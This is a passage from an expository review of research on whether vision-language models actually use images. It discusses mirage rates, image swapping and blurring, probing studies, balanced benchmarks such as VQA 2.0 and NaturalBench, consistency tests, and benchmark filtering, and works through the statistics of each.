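These results are compatible with high mirage rates. A model that invents a license plate number for every missing photograph has a mirage rate of 100%, but its accuracy is close to zero because it almost never invents the right number. Low accuracy without pictures shows that the answers were hard to guess, but not whether the models declined to answer or made something up. Only declining would be a sign that they had understood what the questions required.

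In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) recorded models' default answers to yes/no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. They also tested the models with the X-ray removed or replaced by another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or reversed. The table shows what happened to answers that were originally correct.

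| Model | Kept with no X-ray (%) | Changed with another X-ray, same correct answer (%) | Changed with another X-ray, opposite correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Declined every question | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

Qwen3-VL did use the X-rays, although it kept nearly two thirds of its correct answers without them. When the X-rays were swapped, it changed its answer almost twice as often if the swap reversed the correct answer as if the correct answer stayed the same. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so its answers did not follow what the X-rays showed. It kept 86% of its correct answers without an X-ray because it nearly always said "no", with or without one. A fifth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question whatever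 it was shown.

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that accuracy without a picture depends on a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct. Swapping the picture for another is a better test of whether the model uses it. The first three models kept about half of their initially correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong, so they did not use the X-rays reliably.

Gemma-4 was also the only one of these models to consistently decline to answer questions about the wrong image. When the researchers showed it a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, it declined 1,599 of 1,852 questions, usually responding that there was no chest. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma answered "no" to every question about the cat. Those answers are literally true, since a cat photograph shows no sign of pneumonia, but they could mislead a doctor who had uploaded the wrong file.

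### What the format, the benchmark and the model contribute

No study varied the format, the benchmark and the model together, so we can't say which matters most. Several comparisons do change one while holding the others roughly constant.

The required form of the answer can greatly affect results. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 89.9%. The accuracy a model can keep by guessing alone depends on the number of options, from half on balanced yes/no questions to almost none on open-ended ones.

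The benchmark matters just as much. Across Asadi and colleagues' four models, the average mirage score ranged from about 60% on one benchmark to 99% on another. An uneven mix of correct answers can also help a model that receives no pictures. The correct answer to 452 of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions was "yes". A language model that received no X-rays scored 91.8% on them, 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4 with the X-rays, because it said "yes" to almost everything. On another 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always saying "no".

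Models also differ on identical questions, as the table shows. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion. But Mistral-Small-4, the largest model in the X-ray study, was one of the two that did not use the X-rays properly.

### Training models to decline

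*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* blames ordinary training for much of the problem. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it considers the correct answer. A model that ignores pictures can still learn how often each answer is correct for each question. Its average penalty is then higher than that of an ideal model by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, A is the answer, Q the question and V the picture. The difference is the amount of information that pictures add once the question is known.

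For some questions, the picture adds very little information about the answer. In VQA 1.0, "yes" was correct for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock", which leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty for the picture to remove. For "Is the man standing", where "no" was correct 69% of the time, the picture could remove up to 0.89 bits. Training mostly on questions like the first therefore does little to reward a model for using the picture.

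The proposed remedy trains the model with blank and wrong pictures, which it would otherwise never see. The model first learned to match questions with suitable pictures. It was then trained on 3,000 questions, each with four pictures: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and one of a completely different kind. From these it learned to answer only when it had the right picture.

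The method lowered the mirage rate for all ten models tested, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Picture shown | Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Answered as if the picture were suitable | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, of a different kind | Answered as if the picture were suitable | 23.7 | 3.5 |
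| Wrong, of the same kind | Answered as if the picture were suitable | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Right | Wrongly declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Another patient's X-ray remained the hardest case. A black picture is unsuitable for any question about what it shows, but to tell whether an X-ray is the wrong one, the model has to compare its details with the question. People found this hard too. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to wrong pictures of the same kind, but 13 of 140 replies to black ones.

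The last row shows the downside of the improvement. In one training run, another model, InternVL3-8B, reached the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but when given the right picture, it declined to answer 44.3% of the questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The choice of training examples mattered more than practice in refusing. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained only on questions with the right pictures, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding examples with black pictures taught it to decline when the picture was black, but it still answered about 92% of the questions with wrong pictures. Training examples that paired unanswerable general questions with valid pictures left the overall mirage rate at 77.3%.

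### Covering and blurring parts of the picture

A model that handles a missing picture well might still make little use of the details in a picture it has. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. The models scored 94–98% with normal pictures, 85–89% with half of the picture blacked out, and 76–81% with three quarters blacked out. With no picture, they scored 50–57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

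The models clearly used the pictures, but they could often answer correctly with most of a picture missing. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a quarter of a photograph may still show part of a bus, and a visible stove suggests a kitchen, where a refrigerator is likely. Lan and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how much the scores should have dropped.

They also covered only the object that the question asked about. When they blacked out its exact shape, the models still said it was there in 67–94% of cases. The shape may have revealed the object, since a black patch shaped like a baseball glove strongly suggests a baseball glove. Covering a whole rectangle around the object lowered the range to 44–84%. Even then, "yes" can be a sensible answer, because the object may well be behind the rectangle.

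Replacing the object with something else is a fairer test, because the correct answer becomes "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B did so 35% of the time, slightly more often than its smaller versions.

A model's confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. Lan and colleagues measured the decision margin, log p(yes) − log p(no). If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a margin of 4 gives "yes" a probability of 98% and a margin of 1 gives it 73%, so the more likely answer is "yes" in both cases. Covering or replacing the object generally reduced the margin, so the models responded to some of the change even when they repeated their answers.

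The models could also answer "unknown", but most rarely did, whatever happened to the picture. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, which chose "unknown" for about 80% of pictures that were mostly random noise, but never when there was no picture.

Lotfinia and colleagues provide the human comparison that most of these studies lack. They blacked out the region of an X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Two radiologists who answered from the remaining image changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. The three VLMs that used the X-rays changed between 20.5% and 27.7%. A model giving the same answer without the marked region is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't using the image. The finding may extend beyond the marked region, and the radiologists' boxes were often inaccurate.

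### The 97% figure

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports that six vision-language models tested on three benchmarks ignored a change to the relevant part of the picture in 40–97% of cases. The highest figure, 97%, comes from one model on one benchmark.

Zhang used one program to find the part of the picture that the question was about, blurred it, and compared the probabilities that the VLM gave to each possible first token of its answer before and after. The measure, the Visual Sensitivity Index, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

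VSI = Σ_t p(t | x, q) log [p(t | x, q) / p(t | x′, q)]

where x is the original picture, x′ the blurred version and t a token. It is zero if nothing changes. Zhang counts the model as insensitive when the index is below 0.05.

This threshold allows noticeable changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and that of "no" rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the index is

0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.80) + 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.20) ≈ 0.037

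so the model counts as insensitive even though it now considers "no" twice as likely. The blur may also have missed the evidence. The proportion of insensitive cases was usually highest on a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, where it is hard to find one relevant region. When Zhang blurred whole pictures instead, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive in only 6% of cases, compared with 41.5% when only the relevant region was blurred.

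Different models tended to be insensitive to the blur in the same cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, so the results partly reflect the questions. Insensitivity didn't always go with more mistakes. Qwen3-VL-8B made more mistakes on the questions where the blur affected it least in the POPE benchmark, but fewer on such questions in MMVP.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until objects had no recognisable outline. On average across twelve benchmarks, two Qwen2.5-VL models kept the same answer at every step for 32.2% and 28.7% of questions, and an older LLaVA model did so for 48.1%.

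On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur level. But about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on visual detail.

At least some of this result has a simpler explanation, which is that a model may answer "no" whenever it can't make out the object. All of its original "no" answers would then stay the same when the picture was blurred, and would be correct as often as before. Its "yes" answers would change to "no", and overall accuracy would fall towards the share of questions whose correct answer is "no". Such a model would be using the picture properly when the picture is clear, though when the picture is blurred it should say that it can't tell.

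### Information that a model has but does not use

A model may fail to respond to a visual detail because it never extracted the detail from the picture, or because it extracted the detail but didn't use it. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, like the one He and Chen used.

Zhang trained probes on the activity of each model's vision encoder, the part that processes the picture first. On 83 questions where blurring the relevant region had little effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones 72–79% of the time, so the encoders' activity contained information about the blur. The six models changed their most probable answer on only 2–11% of the same questions. But detecting blur is easier than reading the detail that the question asks about, and if the rest of the picture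 still made the correct answer clear, the answer should not have changed.

Zhou and colleagues tested a more relevant kind of change by asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B to count legs or similar features in 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. Alam found the same kind of failure with animals that had an unusual number of legs.

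The researchers then trained a separate probe for each layer of the model to read the correct count from that layer's activity at the end of the prompt. For about half of the edited pictures where the model answered with the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct number a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. In later layers, the familiar number became more probable than the correct one.

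A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use, so Zhou and colleagues also intervened in the model. While it processed an ordinary picture, they replaced its activity at the end of the prompt with the activity from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the model's scores towards the edited count.

Replacing the activity in early layers had almost no effect. Replacing it at layer 26 of 36 multiplied the odds that the model would answer with the edited count rather than the familiar one by about 1.07 on average, and replacing it at layer 27 multiplied them by about 1.25. Even at the last layer, where the replacement reproduces the model's full response to the edited picture, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.35, so the extra leg had little influence on the answer.

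The model may still use the information in its middle layers. The replacement changed the activity only at the end of the prompt, so later layers could draw on the ordinary picture in the rest of the prompt and undo an early replacement. Information may also reach the end of the prompt only in late layers when a model answers correctly. Together, the probes and replacements do show that the 3-billion-parameter model often gave the wrong count when the right one was available inside it, which a simple failure to detect the extra leg can't explain.

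Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in models that did have the picture. A reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the picture, so they compared each reply with the model's reply to the same question without the picture. If the two gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the picture "mirage-like". If the model had said it couldn't answer when the picture was missing, they labelled the reply with the picture "non-mirage-like". They then collected pairs of rewordings of the same question whose replies had received different labels.

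With these pairs, simple probes of the main stream of activity predicted the labels with 72.2% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% in Qwen3-VL-32B across three benchmarks. A classifier that saw only the words of the replies scored 64.9% and 52.2%, and guessing would give about 50%. The probes therefore detected a little information beyond the wording.

Probes that used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture did much better, reaching 97.4% in one case. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the probes had access to the model's activity when it answered without the picture, and the label depends largely on whether the model declined to answer then.

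The labels also don't always show whether a model used the picture. A model might use an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia, then guess the same answer when the X-ray is missing. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that they have not tested causes.

They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from cues in the text. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. To find out how much the text helps, they compared the probability of the correct answer a* given the question q with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

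log p(a* | q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, so the questions made the correct answers more likely. The average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans. Mirage-like replies were also common there, even though the text gave the model little help. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a hint of false pictures, but it could also mean that the model has default answers to short medical questions, as several models did in the chest X-ray study.

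## Tests designed so that shortcuts fail

A model that nearly always answers "no" will score well on any test where "no" is usually correct. Researchers can detect this afterwards by swapping the pictures, or they can design the test so that such a model scores poorly from the start. Every such design blocks some shortcuts but not others, so the meaning of a high score depends on which ones it blocks.

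### One question, two pictures

VQA 2.0 targets answer priors, which let a system score well by giving the most common answer to each kind of question. For each question in VQA 1.0, Goyal and colleagues showed a worker 24 pictures that an image classifier represented much like the question's original picture. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new picture.

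If one picture shows a red ball and the other a blue one, a system that receives only the question "What color is the ball?" can't tell them apart and gets at least one wrong. The balancing is incomplete, though. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for example because the object was tiny or the alternative was rare, as with bananas that aren't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one.

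The table shows percent accuracy for systems trained and tested on the two versions.

| System | Trained and tested on 1.0 | Trained on 1.0, tested on 2.0 | Trained on part of 2.0 (same size as 1.0), tested on 2.0 | Trained on all of 2.0, tested on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Question and picture, no attention | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
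| Question and picture, with attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The 2016 winner lost about 6 points on the balanced questions, mostly on yes/no questions, where its accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Training on all of VQA 2.0, which is about twice as large as the original training set, raised its overall score to 59.14%. Training on a balanced set of the original size raised it to only 56.08%, so more than half of the recovery came from having more data.

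A system that gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair can still be right about one of them, so pairing limits its score to about 50%, ignoring partial credit. A question-only score above 40% therefore doesn't mean the design failed. Scoring the two pictures together removes this advantage. After training on VQA 1.0, the system with attention scored 50.31% on individual questions, but it was right about both pictures in only 13.5% of the pairs and gave both the same answer in 59.9%. After training on VQA 2.0, it was right about both in 17.7% of the pairs and gave both the same answer in 49.4%.

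Balanced pairs test how well a system uses the picture more than how well it reads the question. Both pictures come with the same question, so the system never has to distinguish that question from a similar one. A system that read only the word "color" and named the color of the most prominent object could answer correctly for both pictures of the ball.

### Two questions, two pictures

*NaturalBench* (2024) adds a second question. Suppose one picture shows a red ball and a brown bat, and another shows a brown ball and a red bat. The correct answers are as follows.

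| | Picture 1: red ball, brown bat | Picture 2: brown ball, red bat |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the ball red?" | Yes | No |
| "Is the bat red?" | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer across each row, and a model that ignores the questions gives the same answer down each column. Either model gets exactly two of the four answers right and scores zero, because group accuracy requires all four.

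A model that guesses at random gets each answer right half the time, and all four with probability

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%

A model that ignores the pictures can't do better than 1/16 by varying its answers. If it answers "yes" to the first question with probability a and to the second with probability b, it gets all four right with probability a(1 − a) × b(1 − b). This is largest when a and b are both one half, where it equals 1/16.

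The benchmark is built from pairs of captioned pictures that older models such as CLIP had matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT wrote questions that have opposite answers for the two pictures in a pair, and two people had to agree on every answer. The English part has 7,600 question-picture combinations, each with two possible answers. To check the design, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the pictures. It did no better than chance on the other half, although the same training had raised it well above chance on six earlier benchmarks.

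The next table gives the results in percent. I added the last column, which shows what group accuracy would be if a model's four answers were right or wrong independently of one another.

| | Single answers | Both pictures right for a question | Both questions right for a picture | All four right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
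| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The best model here, o3 from 2025, is 11 points behind people on single answers and 37 points behind on groups. Most of the wider gap arises because all four answers in a group must be right, which turns 86% accuracy on single answers into 55% on groups. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is more revealing because its group accuracy is well below what its single answers would predict. One would expect this from a model that often gives the same answer twice and so gets one right and one wrong. Smaller models have improved since then. In tests by Abhinandan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1%, close to the 2024 score of a model nine times its size.

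All but one of the 55 models answered both questions about a picture correctly more often than they answered the same question correctly for both pictures. The models were slightly better at telling the questions apart than at telling the pictures apart, so neglecting the question is probably not their main problem on this test.

Part of the problem is a preference for answers such as "yes" or "B". The researchers measured this by taking each model's probabilities for the two answers and shifting the threshold between them, separately for each group, until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. The adjustment also makes the test easier, because there are only six ways to divide four answers into two and two, so guessing now scores about 17%. The gains are much larger than that, however, so the models often had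 the relevant information but too strong a preference for one answer.

The crossed design can't show how much of each question a model uses. In the example above, the two questions differ by one word, and a model that ignored that word would fail. But if the questions were "Is the ball red?" and "Are the people outdoors?", a model could pass using only the words "ball" and "outdoors".

A model may also get a group right partly by luck. Rosenfeld and colleagues reworded the questions and altered the pictures in NaturalBench, and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the same answer through every change for only about half of the items. Most of the picture changes were small, such as a shift of a few pixels, but some added distracting text like "Answer 'No'".

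Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved nine puzzles with the pictures and two without them, while people averaged 96.1%. Guessing rarely works on this test, but the low score is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.5 understands questions, because it may have understood a question but miscounted.

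### Questions whose answers follow from one another

A system can learn to answer "How many birds?" without learning what its answer implies. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, tested for this by generating new questions from old ones. If the answer to "How many birds?" is "1", the answer to "Are there any birds?" must be "yes", and the answer to "Are there 2 birds?" must be "no". One system in the study correctly answered "1" to the first question but answered "no" to the second and "yes" to the third.

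The researchers' program used grammatical rules to generate three kinds of question. One restates the original answer ("Did the man paint the wall?"), another asks about something the answer requires ("Are there any birds?"), and the third asks about something it rules out ("Is this a kitchen?" about a bathroom). To check that the implications were valid, they gave people the original question and answer but no picture. People answered 99% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They attempted only 13% of unrelated questions about the same pictures.

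Consistency is the percentage of implied questions that a system answers correctly, counting only those whose original question it also answered correctly. The table shows consistency for three systems, including Kazemi and Elqursh's.

| System | Ordinary accuracy | Restated | Required | Ruled out | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and Elqursh's | 61.5 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 72.7 |
| Count | 65.2 | 81.2 | 92.0 | 42.8 | 75.0 |
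| BAN | 64.5 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 72.5 |

The last column makes the systems look better than they are. In the paper's examples, the correct answer is "yes" for the first two kinds of question and "no" for the third. If that holds throughout, about three quarters of the correct answers to the implied questions are "yes", and a program that always said "yes" would be roughly as consistent as these systems. The questions about what an answer rules out are the real test, and the systems did no better than guessing on those.

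The systems did worst on questions like "Are there 2 birds?" when the right number was one. Their consistency on these questions was between 22% and 35%, and Count, which has a special module for counting, scored lowest. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers in the dataset but only 0.3% of the questions, so the systems had learned to produce numbers but had little training in reading them. The errors are good evidence that the systems did not understand the question, because they had just counted the same birds correctly.

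Adding generated implications to the training data mostly taught the systems the program's way of asking questions. Consistency on new questions from the same program rose to between 94% and 95%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. On implications written by people, which included negations, number words and comparisons, consistency rose by only 2.6 to 5.6 points, to at most 77.9%.

*Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, by Ray, Sikka and colleagues, introduces a similar dataset, ConVQA, built around single facts such as the color of a balloon. A system that answers "red" when asked for the balloon's color might still answer "no" to "Is the balloon red?"

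Other linked questions are about the evidence for an answer. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that correctly answered "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but then answered that the yellow bananas in the picture were mostly green. The two answers conflict, because mostly green bananas are probably not ripe.

Microsoft's *VQA Introspect* dataset (2020) takes VQA questions that require some reasoning or background knowledge and adds 238,000 simpler sub-questions, written by workers, about what one would need to see to answer them. In a check without the pictures, at least two of three workers could answer 89.3% of the main questions when given the sub-questions and their answers, compared with 52% when given only the main question.

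When systems answered the main question correctly, they got the sub-question wrong 28.14% of the time. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that systems may be right for the wrong reasons. But the figure needs to be compared with the overall error rate on sub-questions, because a system that gets about 28% of them wrong anyway would produce the same result even if its two answers were unrelated.

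There may also be ways to answer the main question without relying on the sub-questions. The check showed that the sub-questions give enough information to answer it, but the researchers considered it too hard to verify that this information was necessary. Someone could judge a banana's ripeness by its brown spots, for example. A wrong sub-answer is therefore weaker evidence than contradictory answers about the number of birds, which can't both be true of any picture.

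### Familiar words in new combinations

A system can also do well by learning the types of question in its training data without learning how the parts of a question combine. CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, balls and cylinders, seemed to leave little room for shortcuts. Its questions are computer-generated too, which made it possible to avoid the lopsided answers of VQA 1.0, and many take several steps to answer. By 2019, several systems were scoring 97–99% on CLEVR.

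*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these systems could handle new combinations of familiar phrases. A CLEVR question can pick out an object by its position ("in front of the yellow thing") or by a match with another object ("the same size as the brown cube"). It can also ask whether two objects have the same color. But CLEVR questions that compare two objects never use a match to pick one out. *CLOSURE* adds questions that do. One asks whether a rubber object that is the same size as the gray cylinder is also the same color as a small, shiny block.

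The test measured what philosophers call systematicity, the ability to interpret any combination of already understood parts. The pictures came from CLEVR, so only the questions were unfamiliar. The table shows the accuracy of three systems on seven kinds of new question.

| New combination | FiLM (%) | MAC (%) | NS-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with an object described by its position | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
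| Position relative to an object described by a match | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| Match within a comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
| Match and position within a comparison | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 |
| Match and position joined by "and" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Match within a count using "or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
| Match and position within a count using "or" | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 |

The first four kinds are yes/no questions, so a score of 66% is not far above guessing. FiLM had scored 97.7% and NS-VQA 99.8% on CLEVR itself.

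The results for NS-VQA are the most useful here because they separate errors in reading the question from errors in seeing the image. The system translates the question into a small program, such as "find the red block, find things of the same size, count them", and ordinary software runs the program on a list of the objects in the scene. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the translator is the only part that learns. When NS-VQA's accuracy falls to 33.3% on questions with "and", it must be translating the questions wrongly.

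A correct translation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Another type of system, a neural module network, has a small network, or module, for each step and connects the modules in the order the program specifies. Even when given the correct programs, one of these networks scored only 44.8% on the simpler "or" questions. Its modules worked in the arrangements they had been trained in, but often failed in new ones. A redesigned version, whose modules pass less information to each other, scored 91.5%.

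Scores also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. NS-VQA's score on the simpler "or" questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across runs. Some copies had evidently learned a much more general rule than others, despite having the same kind of training.

Further training that included only 36 questions of each new kind raised MAC's accuracy from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" questions and from 65.3% to 80.7% on the simpler comparisons. NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven kinds when the examples came with correct programs. So the systems were capable of handling these questions, but ordinary CLEVR training had not taught them to.

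A current vision-language model (VLM) may not fail in the same way, because the earlier systems learned all their English from CLEVR, while a VLM's training data includes phrases like "the same size as" in many other settings. This also makes the test harder to repeat with a VLM, because it is hard to establish which combinations are absent from its training data.

### Different common answers in training and testing

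A test can also defeat answer priors by making them misleading. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018) redivided the existing VQA questions to create VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in which the common answers to each kind of question differ between training and testing. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport" questions in training, it is much less common in the test. Every existing system they tried scored more than 20 points lower on VQA-CP than on the original division.

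Many researchers then proposed methods for improving results on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a number of these methods exploited the way the test was built. Answers that are common in training tend to be uncommon in the test, and a method can use that fact without using the picture any better.

Suppose "tennis" is correct for 80% of the sports questions in training and "skiing" for 20%, and the test reverses the proportions. A system that always answers "tennis" would score 20% on this test, down from 80% if the proportions had stayed the same. But a system that always answers "skiing" would score 80%, even though it also ignores the picture.

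Teney and colleagues tested some deliberately simple methods, and one that gave random answers beat the best published results on some kinds of question. They also criticised two common practices. Because VQA-CP has no separate validation set, researchers often used the test questions to choose between versions of their systems. Researchers who also reported accuracy on ordinary VQA data often retrained their systems on that data first. The two scores therefore came from different trained systems, neither of which had to handle both sets of common answers.

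A high score on VQA-CP is therefore informative only if the method makes no use of the reversal. One way to check is to test the same system, without retraining, on questions whose common answers haven't changed.

### Removing questions that models can answer without the picture

Asadi and colleagues proposed filtering existing questions instead of writing new ones. Their method, B-Clean, first gives every question to each model being compared, without the picture. It removes any question that at least one model answers correctly, then tests the models on the rest with the pictures. They applied it to three benchmarks using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it removed about three quarters of the questions from each.

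This sounds as if three quarters of the questions didn't need a picture, but lucky guesses account for many of the removals. If model i answers a share aᵢ of the questions correctly without pictures, and the models' successes are unrelated, the filter removes

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)

Three models guessing at random among four options would each be right a quarter of the time. The filter would therefore remove 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%, of a benchmark's questions, even if every question needed its picture. With five options, it would remove about 49%.

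| Benchmark | Options | Removed (%) | Three random guessers (%) | Three unrelated models with the real scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75.3 | 57.8 | 85.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3 | 48.8 | 82.3 |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0 | 48.8 | 79.0 |

The real figures are well above those for random guessers, as expected from how well these models do without pictures. They are below those in the last column because the models tended to succeed on the same questions, but on MicroVQA this gap is only 2 points. It looks as if most MicroVQA questions contained a modest hint, and which model got which question right was a matter of luck. If instead the wording had made the answer obvious in some questions and been no help in the rest, the models' correct answers should have overlapped much more.

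The next table shows accuracy with pictures before and after filtering.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (%) | MedXpertQA-MM (%) | MicroVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Even with the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. A score this low suggests that the way the questions were selected lowered it. The filter kept only questions that the model had answered incorrectly without the picture. If the model repeats that answer whenever it can't interpret the picture, it will be wrong again.

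A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions from the picture and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right, for a score of 70%. Without the picture, it makes the same guesses on those 40 and guesses at random on the 60. The filter also uses two other models that guess at random. Of the 60 questions the model can answer from the picture, about 25 survive, because all three models must guess wrong, which has a probability of (3/4)³. Of the other 40, the filter removes the 10 the model guessed correctly, and (3/4)² of the remaining 30 survive, or about 17. The model now scores 25 out of 42, or 60%, although it is no worse at using the picture and every question needed it.

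A fourth model with the same abilities, whose guesses were not used in the filtering, would still score about 70%, so 60% is not clearly the better measure of what the model gets from pictures. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering, and that some questions answerable without pictures may remain.

Selection can also increase the share of mislabeled questions. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, good models will seldom choose that answer, so most of those questions will remain after filtering. If the filter removes three quarters of the benchmark, they could make up nearly 20% of what is left.

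Asadi and colleagues emphasise that filtering changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and the changes involved only the other two models. After filtering, those two were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about 5 questions) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about 10 questions). Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

A stricter rule for removing questions would reduce the role of luck. If a model had to choose the right option in every rotation of the list, as in Kołos and colleagues' test, only about 1% of the questions in a four-option benchmark would be removed because one of three random guessers got them right.

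## What accuracy and failure allow us to infer about understanding

To conclude from a high score that a model understands questions, one needs two premises:

1. The model answers a large share of the test's questions correctly.
2. Only a system that understands the questions could do so on this test.
3. Therefore, the model understands the questions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the first is easy to check. The probes described so far count against the second because they show that a system can score well without understanding the questions. The 2017 network was right 61.1% of the time on VQA 1.0, but it answered "very" when asked how fast some bricks were speaking.

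Mudrakarta and colleagues point out that high accuracy indicates a good model only if the test set represents the real task, which is hard to check by hand in a large dataset. For example, Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables, answers "which nation earned the most gold medals?" by picking the first row. This is correct only because that table lists the nations in order of rank. The system's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a set of altered tables.

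The word "only" makes the second premise very strong. A weaker premise, that a system without understanding would be unlikely to score so highly, still gives the conclusion some support, and we can calculate how much.

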